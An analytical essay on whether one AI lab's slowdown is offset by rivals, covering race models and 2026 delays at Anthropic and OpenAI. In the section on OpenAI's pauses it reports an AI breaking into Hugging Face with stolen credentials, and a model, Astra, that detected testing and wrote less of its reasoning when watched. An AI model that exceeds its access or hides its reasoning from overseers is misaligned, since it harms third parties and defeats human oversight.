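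Each lab adds a third of the total hazard, and a catastrophe at any one of them ruins all three. A lab that survives keeps a stake, which is what its business is worth without winning, and may also win a prize worth three times as much. Arriving early helps but doesn't guarantee the prize. A one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5, so a lab a year ahead of two equal rivals wins 55% of the time. Each lab chooses its research share to maximise

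chance of survival × discount for delay × (stake + prize × chance of winning).

### The hurdle for one month's delay

Suppose one of three racing labs considers finishing a month later. Waiting lowers its expected payoff by 0.25%, and the reduced chance of winning the prize lowers it by about another 2.5%. Cutting the total hazard by 0.01 raises the payoff by about 1%, so the delay is worthwhile for the lab only if it cuts the total hazard by about 0.0275. But a lab that slows down alone reduces only its own third of the hazard, so it needs a delay that would cut the total by about 0.083 if all three labs made it. Gan calls this figure, 8.3% a month, the racing lab's hurdle.

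Under a common rule, all three labs delay together. No lab's chance of winning the prize changes and the total hazard falls by the full amount, so the benefit of delaying only has to exceed the 0.25% lost by waiting. Under the common rule that is best for the labs themselves, they put 0.06% of compute into capability research and take 69 months instead of 18, which lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 6%.

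The race is this fast only because the labs both compete for the prize and ignore most of the shared danger. If speed didn't affect the chance of winning, the labs would put only 0.33% of their compute into research. If they still competed for the prize but each counted all the danger it created, they would put in 3.1%. If every lab published each finding immediately, no lab could get ahead, and they would choose the common rule's pace without any rule, but real publication is slower and less complete.

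### When one of the three labs stops

Gan then has one lab cut its research from 50% to 0.06% of its compute while the other two choose freely. The others cut theirs from 50% to 35%, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction from holding all three labs to 0.06%. A milder cut achieves a similar share. If the first lab cuts to 10%, the others cut to 46% and the probability falls to 68%, which is 30% of the reduction from holding all three to 10%.

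Most of the fall in risk comes from the restrained lab itself. A lab contributes a third of 1.386 to the total hazard when racing at 50%, and a third of 0.060 at the common rule's pace. If the two rivals didn't respond, the total would be (0.060 + 2 × 1.386)/3, or about 0.944, which gives a 61% probability of catastrophe.

| What the labs do | Research by each rival | Probability of catastrophe |
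|---|---|---|
| All three race | 50% | 75% |
| One stops, rivals don't respond | 50% | 61% |
| One stops, rivals respond as in the model | 35% | 57% |
| All three follow the common rule | 0.06% | 6% |

About 14 of the 18 points come from the lab's own cut and 4 from its rivals' cuts. The lab gives up 50 points of research compute and its rivals give up 15 each, so the displacement rate is about −60% measured in compute. It is only slightly beyond −20% measured in hazard, because research speed rises with the square root of compute. At 35%, the rivals finish in about 20 months instead of 18.

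The first arrival of the final capability therefore moves by only about two months, even though the risk falls by 18 points. The risk can fall this much with so little change in timing because each lab in the model is a separate source of danger. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, described below, the danger depends only on the most advanced lab. If that were true here, stopping one of three equal labs would change the risk only if its rivals responded, and their slowdown to 35% would lower the risk only to about 71%.

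### When rivals speed up instead

When one lab drops out, its rivals slow down because they have more to lose. With three labs in the race, each has an expected value of two stakes, made up of the stake itself and a one-third chance of a prize worth three stakes. If one lab drops out, the other two each have about an even chance of winning the prize, which raises their expected value to 2.5 stakes. A month's head start is then worth slightly more, about 0.056 of a stake instead of 0.050, because the two are competing for the whole prize. But its value falls from 2.5% to 2.25% of what a catastrophe would destroy, so speed is less attractive.

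With a small prize, the remaining labs speed up instead when a competitor leaves. If the prize is worth half a stake, the competitor's exit raises the gain from a month's head start from 0.71% to 0.75% of a remaining lab's expected payoff. For N equal labs, Gan shows that rivals speed up in response to a small cut if the prize is less than N(N − 2) times the stake. If a lab leaves the contest completely, the same payoff formula gives a lower threshold, N² − 3N + 1.

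| Labs in the race | Rivals speed up after a small cut if the prize is below | Rivals speed up after a complete exit if the prize is below |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Never | Never |
| 3 | 3 stakes | 1 stake |
| 4 | 8 stakes | 5 stakes |
| 5 | 15 stakes | 11 stakes |

In Gan's main case, with three labs and a prize worth three stakes, the other labs don't respond to a slight slowdown by one lab, because the case is exactly on the boundary between speeding up and slowing down. If the slowdown is deep, they slow down too. With four labs and the same prize, they would have reason to speed up whether the slowdown was slight or deep. The direction of the response therefore depends on the assumed size of the prize.

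Gan's lower-risk case starts from a 25% probability of catastrophe instead of 75%. The racing lab's hurdle drops to 1.7% a month, and a common rule lowers the risk to 3.8%. Gan doesn't report the effect of one lab's restraint in this case, but if rivals didn't respond, it would lower the risk to about 18.5%, nearly a third of the reduction from a common rule. Rivals probably wouldn't respond much. For the labs to race at 50% despite the smaller danger, a year's head start must multiply the odds by only about 1.12, so a lab that slows down stays in contention and its rivals' position hardly changes.

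Labs also speed up when the danger falls. If safety research became 25% more productive for everyone and labs kept their old speed, the risk would drop from 75% to 63%. But the labs would raise their research from 50% to 61%, and the risk would end up at 66%. A lab that pauses to develop safety methods and then shares them could set off this response, which in this example undoes about a quarter of the reduction in risk.

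### A leader that waits for its follower

In Gan's model, each lab fixes its speed at the start. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms can change speed at any time, and each sees what the other has done. A safety threshold, such as the state of alignment research, rises at a constant rate that is slower than a firm's top speed. The risk of disaster depends on how far the more capable firm is above this threshold. Each firm's profit grows with its own capability and shrinks with its rival's, until a disaster ends both firms' profits.

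Which outcomes can last depends on how dangerous it is to race:

- If the danger is low, both firms race. Neither can trust an arrangement to keep pace with safety, because breaking it pays whatever the other does.
- If the danger is intermediate, both racing and pacing can last. Each firm races if it expects the other to race, and holds back if it expects the other to do so.
- If the danger is high, a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does, so a race in which both always go at full speed can't last.

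The boundaries depend on how much profit growth a firm loses by slowing down. Suppose a firm's own progress raises its profit at rate α, its rival's progress lowers it at rate β, and safety advances at a fraction g of top speed. If both firms slow to the speed of safety, each loses profit growth of (1 − g)(α − β). If only one slows, it loses (1 − g)α, because its rival does not slow down. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. Racing is the only lasting outcome if the hazard is below 0.5, while either racing or slowing down can last if it is between 0.5 and 1.

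In the pacing outcome, the leader slows to the speed of safety, or pauses if it is already above the threshold, while the follower goes at full speed to catch up. Once they are level, both pace. The follower would have gone just as fast in a race, so the displacement rate is zero during the catch-up. It then turns negative, because the follower goes slower than it would have in a race.

In the racing outcome, the rival keeps going at full speed whatever the leader does. In Fudenberg and Koh's example with a hazard of 0.9, a leader on the safety threshold paces until the rival draws level, then resumes racing, and earns about 1.5% less than if it had raced all along. That small loss is enough to make a profit-seeking firm refuse to slow down. The same slowdown would earn the leader more than racing throughout if the rival then paced too.

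A leader already far above the safety threshold when it considers slowing down would have to wait a long time for safety to catch up, and its existing models would remain dangerous in the meantime. Beyond a certain distance above the threshold, it does better to keep racing. Faster progress on safety and more patient firms both make pacing easier to sustain.

### Hidden capabilities

AI companies use models internally before they release them, so a rival may learn of a change of pace only after some delay. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag between developing a capability and deploying it. A firm that speeds up can then build a lead before its rival notices, and the rival can't undo that lead by racing later.

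With the numbers above and a constant hazard of 0.9, pacing is worth 0.40 to each firm, measured against its starting profit. Breaking away is worth 0.34 if the rival notices at once, and as much as pacing if the rival takes about 0.6 units of the model's time to notice. Fudenberg and Koh don't tie these units to months, so the result shows that there is a limit on this lag, but not how long it is for real companies. They suggest that outside evaluators with access to internal models could shorten the lag.

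Armstrong and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about information. In their model, with two teams and the values used earlier, the chance of disaster is 50% if neither team knows anyone's skill and 67% if both teams know everyone's. The results differ because Armstrong's teams choose only once, so knowing that a rival is close only encourages them to cut corners. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to each other's moves, so seeing a rival's progress makes it risky to break away.

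### Rivals that race regardless

The simplest model of a race is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so one side's restraint doesn't change what the other does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, illustrate it with payoffs of 4 for racing alone, 3 each if neither races, 2 each if both do and 0 for holding back alone. They then lower the payoff from a mutual race to 1, because they think a race is more dangerous than its supporters admit, but racing is still the better choice whatever the rival does.

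Their main objection is that the rival's decision isn't fixed. With their revised payoffs, holding back is better if it lowers the other side's chance of racing by more than a third, for example from 90% to 50%. They intend only the order of the payoffs to matter, so the threshold is an illustration. But it does show that someone who favours restraint on these grounds has to establish a large effect on the rival.

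*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) treats catastrophe as a loss that all players share, so it doesn't affect each player's decision about whether to move first. Only the fear of coming second does, and nothing slows the race. In the models by Gan and by Fudenberg and Koh, the danger does affect the decision because a lab that goes faster adds to it. A lab that believes its speed makes little difference to the danger would behave more like the players in the preemption model.

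### More firms with the same resources

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety in a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at a wide range of mental work. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes into speed and a catastrophe becomes more likely. Beyond a certain number of firms, all of them keep racing even though each expects AGI to do it more harm than good. A firm that dropped out would lose its chance of winning and still suffer from any disaster.

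In one model of the AI race, rivals respond to restraint by slowing down. UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the model's three authors work, reports that if one company can credibly commit to more safety and less speed, its competitors should do the same. The company may even gain from this. Its competitors must believe the commitment, though, because a promise that the company could quietly drop gives them no reason to change course.

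The result about the number of firms is also relevant to a lab that leaves the race and passes everything it has, including chips and staff, to its competitors. Fewer firms would then share the same total resources, and the model implies that less would go into speed, so the handover wouldn't by itself make the race faster. However, the comparison is between industries that have finished adjusting, so it leaves out the months in which the remaining firms absorb what they have gained.

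### A foreign follower that learns from the leader

*Agreements Have a Clock* models a rival country that is six months behind the leader and always develops at full speed, so it can't choose to go faster when the leader slows down. If the leader stops, the follower slows down too, because it has less to learn from the leader.

A common rule that suits the leading country's labs can therefore be too slow to keep the country ahead. At the 0.06% research share, the follower overtakes the leader after about 14 months. The leader has to put at least 0.85% of its compute into capability research to stay ahead until it finishes.

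Gan compares several ways for the leader to hold back while the follower carries on:

| Leader's course | Catastrophe from the leader's AI | Catastrophe from the follower's AI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 67% | 13% | 80% |
| 12-month pause for safety research, then resume | 19% | 10% | 29% |
| 2.5% research throughout | 24% | 33% | 57% |
| 0.85% research throughout | 13% | 59% | 72% |
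| Cap on the leader's monthly hazard | 49% | 47% | 97% |

With 0.85% research, the leader's own risk falls by 54 points and the follower's rises by 46, which cancels about 85% of the benefit. Under the cap, the follower's risk rises by almost twice as much as the leader's falls. The follower doesn't speed up in either case, but it gets further before the leader finishes, because a low research share slows the leader from start to finish and the cap holds it back near the end, when models are most dangerous. Part of the increase also comes from cases where the leader no longer causes a catastrophe and the follower then has time to cause one.

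The early pause does much better. The leader stops while its models are least dangerous and uses the time for safety research. It then makes up most of the delay with its larger stock of compute and still finishes first. Catching up helps the restraint succeed, because a leader that stayed a full year behind schedule would give the follower more time to become dangerous.

These figures assume that all danger ends when the first country finishes, perhaps because its AI can protect everyone. If the danger from the follower continues until it finishes too, the 12-month pause lowers the risk only from 99% to 94%. The case for letting the leader pause and then hurry therefore depends on what the leader can do about its rival after winning.

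### Pauses while compute keeps growing

If both countries pause for 12 months, the risk is 27%, only slightly lower than the 29% when the leader pauses alone. The follower's participation matters more in a longer pause, because it lets the leader wait without being overtaken. A joint pause of 24 months lowers the risk to 7%, again assuming that the first country to finish ends the danger.

But both countries keep adding chips during the pause. A follower that would need 12 months to catch up with a halted leader at the start of the pause would need only 8.6 months after a year and 5.7 after two, although the visible gap hasn't changed. Each country therefore has less and less time to discover cheating and respond.

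*Agreements Have a Clock* combines these times with assumed values for winning, losing and inspecting. In the main example, inspections are worth their cost to both countries for about 19 months, and halving that cost extends the period to about 32 months. If the countries are equal in capability and compute, the agreement lasts about 12 months when a year of secret progress would be decisive, and it can't start if six months of secret progress would be enough.

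### How far the results depend on the assumptions

None of these models estimates how real labs respond to one another. In Gan's model, the 18 months and the 75% risk come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and the labs' 50% research share is an assumption. Gan then sets how much a head start matters so that the model's labs race that fast. The 8.3% hurdle follows from those choices, so it isn't evidence that real labs demand that much before accepting a delay.

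The fit also fails when the full-speed risk is below about 12%, because the labs then go faster than 50% even if arriving early doesn't help them win the prize. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5 to 10%, though those answers aren't specifically about a rapid takeoff. A lab that puts the risk in that range would already race harder than Gan assumes, and one that ignored the risk would go as fast as its compute allowed. Such a lab could speed up little when a rival stops, and would have little reason to slow down.

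In Gan's model, each lab keeps its own compute, so a lab that holds back frees none for its rivals. If the two rivals instead took over all the research compute that the third gave up and used it for research, each would do as much research as a lab with a 75% share. They would finish in about 16 months instead of 18, and the probability of catastrophe would be about 66%. That is worse than the 61% with no response but still better than the original 75%, even with a displacement rate of 100% in compute, because the extra chips add less and less speed and the restrained lab is no longer a danger itself.

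The labs in Gan's model wouldn't use the chips this way, however. They already give 45% of their compute to customers, whose payments don't count in the payoff. They could do more research at any time but choose not to. Real labs are short of chips and need their customers' money, so released compute is more likely to speed up their research than it would be in the model.

The labs in the model are also equally careful. If the lab that stops had created only half as much danger as each of its rivals, and the rivals did not respond, the risk would fall from 75% to about 67%, not 61%. All the labs in the model lose everything in a catastrophe, whereas a lab has much less reason to avoid causing harm that falls mainly on other people, such as a cyberattack with a stolen model, unless it expects to pay for the damage.

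Gan's labs keep the same research share throughout, so the model can't represent a lab that pauses for a few weeks and then catches up, or a rival that speeds up when it sees the pause. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can do both, but safety in their model improves at the same rate whether or not either firm pauses. The model therefore omits the extra safety progress a lab can make by moving engineers from capability research to safety during a delay, as Anthropic did.

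## What happened when AI companies held back in 2026?

In February 2026 Anthropic wrote the displacement argument into company policy. It withdrew its promise to keep the danger from its own models acceptably low whatever its competitors did, because competitors might not do the same. By the end of the year it had still held back several times on its own, and so had OpenAI.

### A promise that depends on rivals

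Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy required stricter protections against misuse and theft if a model gained certain capabilities, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon. A 2024 update kept the commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, so Anthropic would have to stop if it couldn't build the safeguards in time.

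Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in force since 24 February 2026, describes a collective action problem in which the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this had not yet happened but was likely enough to prepare for.

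This reasoning doesn't require rivals to speed up. If they continued at the same pace, the displacement rate would be zero, and the pause would still remove the danger from the paused lab's own models. In Gan's model of three equal labs, removing one lab's danger lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 61%. The world would become less safe only if the lost safety research would have reduced risk by more than the pause does, or if rivals did speed up and were more careless. Anthropic's policy doesn't estimate either effect.

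Displacement was one of several reasons for the change. When announcing the new version, Anthropic (2026) also said that its tests no longer clearly showed whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, and that governments had been slow to act on safety. Some safeguards might also be impossible for one company to build. RAND, an American research institute, had concluded that protection against the most capable state hackers was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. A promise to pause until such protection existed could have meant pausing indefinitely.

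An appendix sets out what Anthropic will still do, depending on its competitors:

| Situation | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument for its safety | Match or exceed the competitors' protections, and delay until it can |
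| A competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

A leader that waits can delay a new capability only by the length of its lead, and under the first commitment Anthropic promises to wait no longer than that. A longer wait could still reduce the danger from Anthropic's own models, but the commitment does not account for this.

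The conditions are also hard to meet. Anthropic counts a model as highly capable if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, which sounds similar but uses a different comparison period. Even if a model passed the threshold, Anthropic would need clear evidence about its rivals' unreleased models, and it could hardly have been certain that it was alone. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes Google's Logan Kilpatrick, who said in September that the company was seeing early signs of AI improving itself.

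The forum post *Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm in corporate* describes how the commitment would work for a lab with a two-month lead. In this scenario, the lab's tests and monitoring fail, so it has to delay until it fixes them or uses up its lead. While it delays, it loses perhaps $2 billion of market value a day, or about $120 billion over two months. The lab would therefore probably try the cheapest fixes before stopping any training.

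Anthropic must also take extra steps if it considers the industry's overall risk high but proceeds partly because other companies' models pose that risk anyway. It must describe how its capabilities and safeguards compare with theirs and what it has done to raise the alarm. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the directors, must both approve. The policy doesn't require Anthropic to estimate what rivals would do if it stopped, although the displacement argument depends on that.

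OpenAI had adopted a similar clause earlier. Its 2025 safety framework allows it to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, according to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026). If several companies have such clauses, one careless release could weaken safeguards at more than one of them. Carelessness would then spread the way restraint does when actions are strategic complements.

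### What the critics reply

In June 2026 Anthropic offered to slow down if every rival did the same. TechTrenches called this a pledge that Anthropic would never have to keep, because at least one rival would always refuse. That is a fair description of the pledge on its own, but a conditional offer can still be useful if it makes a later agreement easier.

Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause if every relevant company and country took part. His answer would show whether his opposition depends on displacement. Amodei opposes a pause partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. He also expects great benefits from AI and believes that people can build it safely, and those two reasons would remain even if China stopped as well.

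Other people want careful companies to stop even if their rivals don't. The writer Scott Alexander calls this position SURA, for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness", and opposes it. According to Mowshowitz, in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Alexander supports a worldwide pause but doubts it will happen. Without one, he thinks, much depends on whether frontier companies take alignment seriously, so persuading those companies and their employees to leave would be a mistake. Mowshowitz answers that people helping to build something that might kill everyone need a very good reason not to stop.

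Alexander's argument would hold even if the displacement rate were zero, as long as a careful company's influence at the frontier does more good than its models do harm. People who weigh that good and harm differently will disagree about unilateral restraint even if they agree on how rivals would respond.

### The delayed release of Mythos

Anthropic held back its model Mythos from February to June 2026. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* discusses the cybersecurity risks that an early version revealed. The hold delayed the general public's access to the model but not Anthropic's own, and Anthropic's other models remained on sale.

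A lab that delays a release loses some of its lead even if no rival reacts, so Amodei's later remark that the hold had probably lost Anthropic much of a several-month lead does not by itself show displacement. If Anthropic was six months ahead in February and its rivals kept to their plans, then after a four-month hold the first rival would release an equally capable model only two months after Mythos. Anthropic would have lost two thirds of its lead with a displacement rate of zero, and the public would still have got the capability four months later than without the hold.

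Displacement would mean that a rival released such a model earlier than it had intended, and nobody has published evidence of that. The hold may even have slowed Chinese labs slightly by leaving them less to copy. ChinaTalk expects release delays in general to have this effect.

### OpenAI's pauses

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI had broken into the AI company Hugging Face, using stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw in its servers. On 18 August, Kahn (2026) reported in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* that OpenAI had described a two-week pause in training and new security controls after the attack.

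80,000 Hours describes OpenAI pausing its biggest training run for a few weeks after finding that its new model, Astra, was extremely good at hacking. The two accounts may describe the same pause or two overlapping ones. Either way, OpenAI gave up training time to improve security and run more tests.

About half the time, Astra detected that it was being tested, and it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI that they couldn't judge whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. But on 28 September, OpenAI halted the rollout of one version, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its own researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

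OpenAI's competitors kept releasing models. Anthropic brought out Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, five weeks after Kahn's report. That is too little time to plan, train and test a new frontier model, so Anthropic must have been working on it already. Ten days before the release, Amodei had published an essay calling on the whole industry to slow down. *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, in The Indian Express, reports that he cited the Hugging Face attack as one of his reasons and that Altman publicly agreed that development had to slow down.

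### Anthropic's measures in the autumn

Anthropic delayed pretraining from November to January, the clearest case of a lab slowing its own progress. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if security and alignment weren't good enough by January. Engineers moved to safety work from the teams that pretrain models, run them for users, and improve them by reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards good answers. Anthropic also found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*.

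Under the second measure, Anthropic waits 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. During the wait, older models can continue this research, and the new model can do safety work as soon as Anthropic approves it for internal use. Without the wait, the new model could speed up work on its successor. By May 2026 Claude was already writing over 80% of the code that went into Anthropic's internal systems, according to an Anthropic document that Fudan University summarises. Amodei wants Congress to require every frontier company to wait 60 to 90 days.

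Anthropic also stopped the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. It had released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, three weeks before Amodei announced these measures, and continued to sell them. TechTrenches objects that everything Anthropic needed to sell that quarter arrived on schedule. That is accurate, but it concerns how much the company sacrificed. A delay in training can reduce danger even if the company sacrifices nothing, and rivals have less to gain when a lab keeps its customers.

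Amodei is willing to delay for six weeks but opposes a full pause, and the two positions are compatible. He calls six weeks substantial because the gaps between American labs seldom exceed a few months, and their lead over China seldom exceeds six to 12 months. A leader can delay for less time than its lead without being overtaken, provided its rivals don't speed up much.

### What rivals did during the delay

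While Anthropic held back, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Google says the last, Gemini 4 Neon, ranks first among coding agents on an index by the testing company Artificial Analysis. Freedom Bunker cites a reaction contrasting Google's progress with Amodei's call for government limits. Someone might conclude from the order of events that Google was taking over what Anthropic had given up.

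The dates make this unlikely. Anthropic first disclosed the delay in its stock-market prospectus on 26 October, and Amodei announced it on 30 November. Google began its series of releases before the prospectus and finished it before Amodei's announcement. Only 23 days passed between the prospectus and the release of Neon, whereas OpenAI reportedly needed 90 to 100 days just to train GPT-4. At most, Google could have released models it had already trained earlier than planned. If it responded to the delay by training more models, those would probably appear in 2027.

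OpenAI responded publicly within hours of Amodei's announcement. UA.News reports that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become. The proposal concerned future rules, so it doesn't show whether OpenAI changed its own pace.

The usual routes for displacement were also fairly limited. Anthropic moved its researchers to other internal work, and six weeks was too short for it to give up its rented chips. Customers had little reason to leave, because Fable 5.2 scored 65 points on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index in late November, the most of any public model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Anthropic is more likely to lose customers if its hold on general releases lasts, since other companies can release better models while Anthropic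 keeps its newest ones to itself.

Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI, although purchases by index funds make the rise hard to interpret. The loss of $2 billion a day in the forum scenario didn't occur, but that scenario concerned a company whose safety checks had failed, not one that had chosen a short delay in advance.

Chinese labs seemed to fall further behind in the same weeks. Their leading model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47 on the same index, and Tom's Hardware reports that their lag could grow from between three and six months to about nine. If Anthropic's restraint had caused this, the displacement rate would be negative, but there are more obvious explanations. The United States had tightened its rules on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies through data centres elsewhere in Asia, and the Chinese company Zhipu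 AI reportedly postponed releases as a result. American labs had also strengthened their defences against distillation. Part of the difference in scores comes from a recent change in how Artificial Analysis calculates the index.

Release dates therefore can't show whether rivals responded. A better test would compare what rivals planned before they learned of the delay with what they did afterwards, such as when they started training runs and how much compute they gave to research. The companies keep this information secret.

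### How much time the measures gain

Anthropic delayed pretraining by six weeks, but the AI Futures Project expects this to postpone dangerous capabilities by only two to three days. Anthropic's own continuing research probably explains most of the difference.

*How slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute*, an essay based on the Project's model, shows how this can happen. It measures a lab's capability by its effective compute, E, which counts both the computation spent on training and the quality of the software. Effective compute grows at the rate

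dE/dt = T × S,

where T is the computation that the lab puts into training each year and S is how much the current software achieves with each unit of it. Research raises S, and it can continue while T is zero.

Suppose T × S normally grows tenfold a year, which is roughly how fast the essay assumes software alone is improving. A lab stops all training for six weeks but keeps doing research and adding chips. When it resumes, T × S is as high as it would have been without the stop. The lab has lost only six weeks of training, and that loss matters less as it adds larger amounts of training to the total.

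| When the capability was due | How late it arrives |
|---|---|
| 3 months after the stop began | About 25 days |
| 1 year after | About 5 days |
| 2 years after | About half a day |

In this simplified example, a capability about 15 months away is delayed by two to three days, and the lab makes up the rest of the six weeks by itself. A capability due within a few months would be delayed much longer.

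The essay's equations model a single company, so they can't produce displacement. An example that Lifland links to includes a Chinese competitor beside the leading lab, and the full simulation may let one overtake the other. But the six weeks can shrink to a few days without any reaction by rivals. The estimate is therefore not evidence that rivals undid the delay. It also doesn't rule out that they will, since a reaction such as a larger training run at Google would add to the effect of Anthropic's own catching-up.

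The true delay may be somewhat longer. The equations treat progress as one continuous training run, but labs sometimes have to start again from scratch. Work that depends on the new pretrained model can't begin until that model is ready, however much the software has improved.

A permanent cut is much harder to make up. If a lab cut all its research and training compute to a tenth, its progress would at first be ten times slower, then partly recover because past training counts for less as software improves. In the essay's median result, the lab takes about six times as long to get from one capability to another, with an 80% range of 3.5 to eight. Under Gan's assumption that research speed rises with the square root of compute, the lab would take only a little over three times as long.

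### Why a short wait gains more than a six-week delay

The 14-day wait should have more effect than the pretraining delay if Anthropic keeps to it, because it applies again to each new frontier model. Lifland gives median estimates for two milestones:

| Wait before a new model may do AI research | Full automation of AI research comes later by | Automation of nearly all white-collar work comes later by |
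|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

Each day of waiting delays the first milestone by about a day and the second by almost two. The second delay is longer because waiting also slows research after the first milestone, when AI models do all the research.

These estimates assume that the wait applies throughout takeoff, the period in which AI takes over AI research. For the longer wait, Lifland also assumes that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which he calls generous. Anthropic has adopted the 14-day wait only as an experiment, which it could end before takeoff, when the wait would matter most.

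Whether the rest of the world gains these weeks depends on which company is ahead. If Anthropic leads by three months, is the only company to adopt the 14-day wait, and nobody reacts, the second milestone is first reached four weeks later than it would have been without the wait. If Anthropic and Google are level, Google still reaches it on the original date. Even then, the wait would reduce the danger from Anthropic's own newest models, because its researchers would have two weeks to study each one before using it to help build the next.

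The AI Futures Project has proposed a far longer wait. Its *How to pace the US frontier*, written a week after the employees' open letter, suggests that the government allow AI research only with models that finished training perhaps nine months earlier. The Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American development stopped completely. Lifland believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, much longer than the American lead, and that neither a single company nor the United States could do it alone.

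The effect of a delay also depends on how the lab uses the time. The Project notes that American companies can't yet keep out government hackers, so China could steal a new capability soon after an American lab develops it. If Anthropic uses the delay to make theft much harder, it could end up further ahead of Chinese labs than if it had started training in November. Nobody outside the company can tell whether 18,000 repairs are enough to make theft that much harder.

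### What outsiders can check

Outsiders have only Anthropic's word for when pretraining was due to start, and TechTrenches points out that the company alone also decides when its security and alignment work is good enough. This makes the displacement rate uncertain, because it depends on the size of the cut. If ordinary technical reasons would have delayed pretraining until January anyway, Anthropic gave up nothing and there was nothing for others to take over. The disclosure in its prospectus makes such a delay unlikely.

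Rivals have the same difficulty. A lab that doubts the delay has less reason either to slow down in return or to speed up in the hope of overtaking Anthropic. Rivals could have reacted before 26 October only if news of the delay had leaked.

Outside evaluators could settle some of these questions. For its November estimate, METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed Anthropic's staff, so the company can open its records to outsiders when it chooses. Amodei wants every frontier lab to give independent evaluators who work inside it roughly the access an employee has, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to this. According to Mowshowitz, they have granted less access than they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

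An evaluator with access to the computing records could probably confirm when a large training run began. The 14-day wait is harder to check, because Anthropic has exempted safety work and decides for itself which work qualifies. Much research improves both safety and capability. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could learn to recognise when a model is helping with AI research, but warns that safety exemptions might make limits on such help easier to evade.

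## Can one actor's restraint lead others to hold back too?

Campaigners often urge their own country to cut emissions first, as an example to the rest of the world. Hoel (1991), in *Global environmental problems*, showed why other countries may respond by cutting less. The argument has three steps:

1. Each country keeps cutting until the next ton would cost it more than the damage it avoids at home.
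2. The more pollution there is, the more damage each extra ton does. If one country cuts more, the next ton therefore matters less to all the others.
3. The others stop cutting sooner, so they emit more than they would have.

The others respond to the reduced danger itself, as the labs in Gan's model do when safety research improves. This doesn't require any factory to move or any price to change.

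Sturm and Weimann (2004), in *Unilateral Emissions Abatement*, give an example with five countries. If one raises its cut from 30 units to 40, each of the other four lowers its cut from 47 to 46. Together, the four undo 4 of the extra 10 units, a displacement rate of 40%. The rate stays below 100% in models of this kind because the others have a reason to cut less only if total pollution has fallen. The rate is zero if every ton does the same damage however much pollution there already is.

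A selfish country can exploit this response by deciding first. In the same example, it cuts 18 units instead of 30 because it knows the others will make up part of the difference.

Early restraint can also weaken a country in later negotiations. If it will cut anyway, other countries benefit whether or not they sign, so they have less to lose if the talks fail and less reason to make concessions. According to Sturm and Weimann, Hoel found that the total cut after negotiations is then smaller than if no country had acted early.

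The countries in Hoel's model already know how much the problem harms them, and they care only about themselves. Hoel explicitly left open whether one country's example might change how the others behave.

### What would make others follow

Others can learn something new from one actor's restraint. In *Unilateral actions* (Brandt 2003), one government privately discovers that cutting emissions is cheap, and what is cheap for it is also cheap for its neighbours. An announcement alone wouldn't convince them of this, but a cut so deep that only a government with low costs would make it is more convincing. Neighbours who infer that their own costs are low then cut more themselves.

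A lab could signal danger in the same way. If delaying a model costs the lab $2 billion, rivals can infer that it expects the delay to prevent more than $2 billion in losses. But if the delay also brings publicity worth $2 billion, a lab that sees no danger could delay at no net cost, so rivals learn nothing. Rivals must also believe that the lab knows something they don't and that this knowledge applies to their own models. If they think the problem comes from the lab's own careless methods, they have no reason to slow down.

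Brandt expects the first mover to be disappointed by how others respond. Countries differ in how strongly they expect others to respond, and the most optimistic country is the most likely to move first. That country has therefore probably overestimated the response, much as the most optimistic actor misjudges the benefit in the unilateralist's curse.

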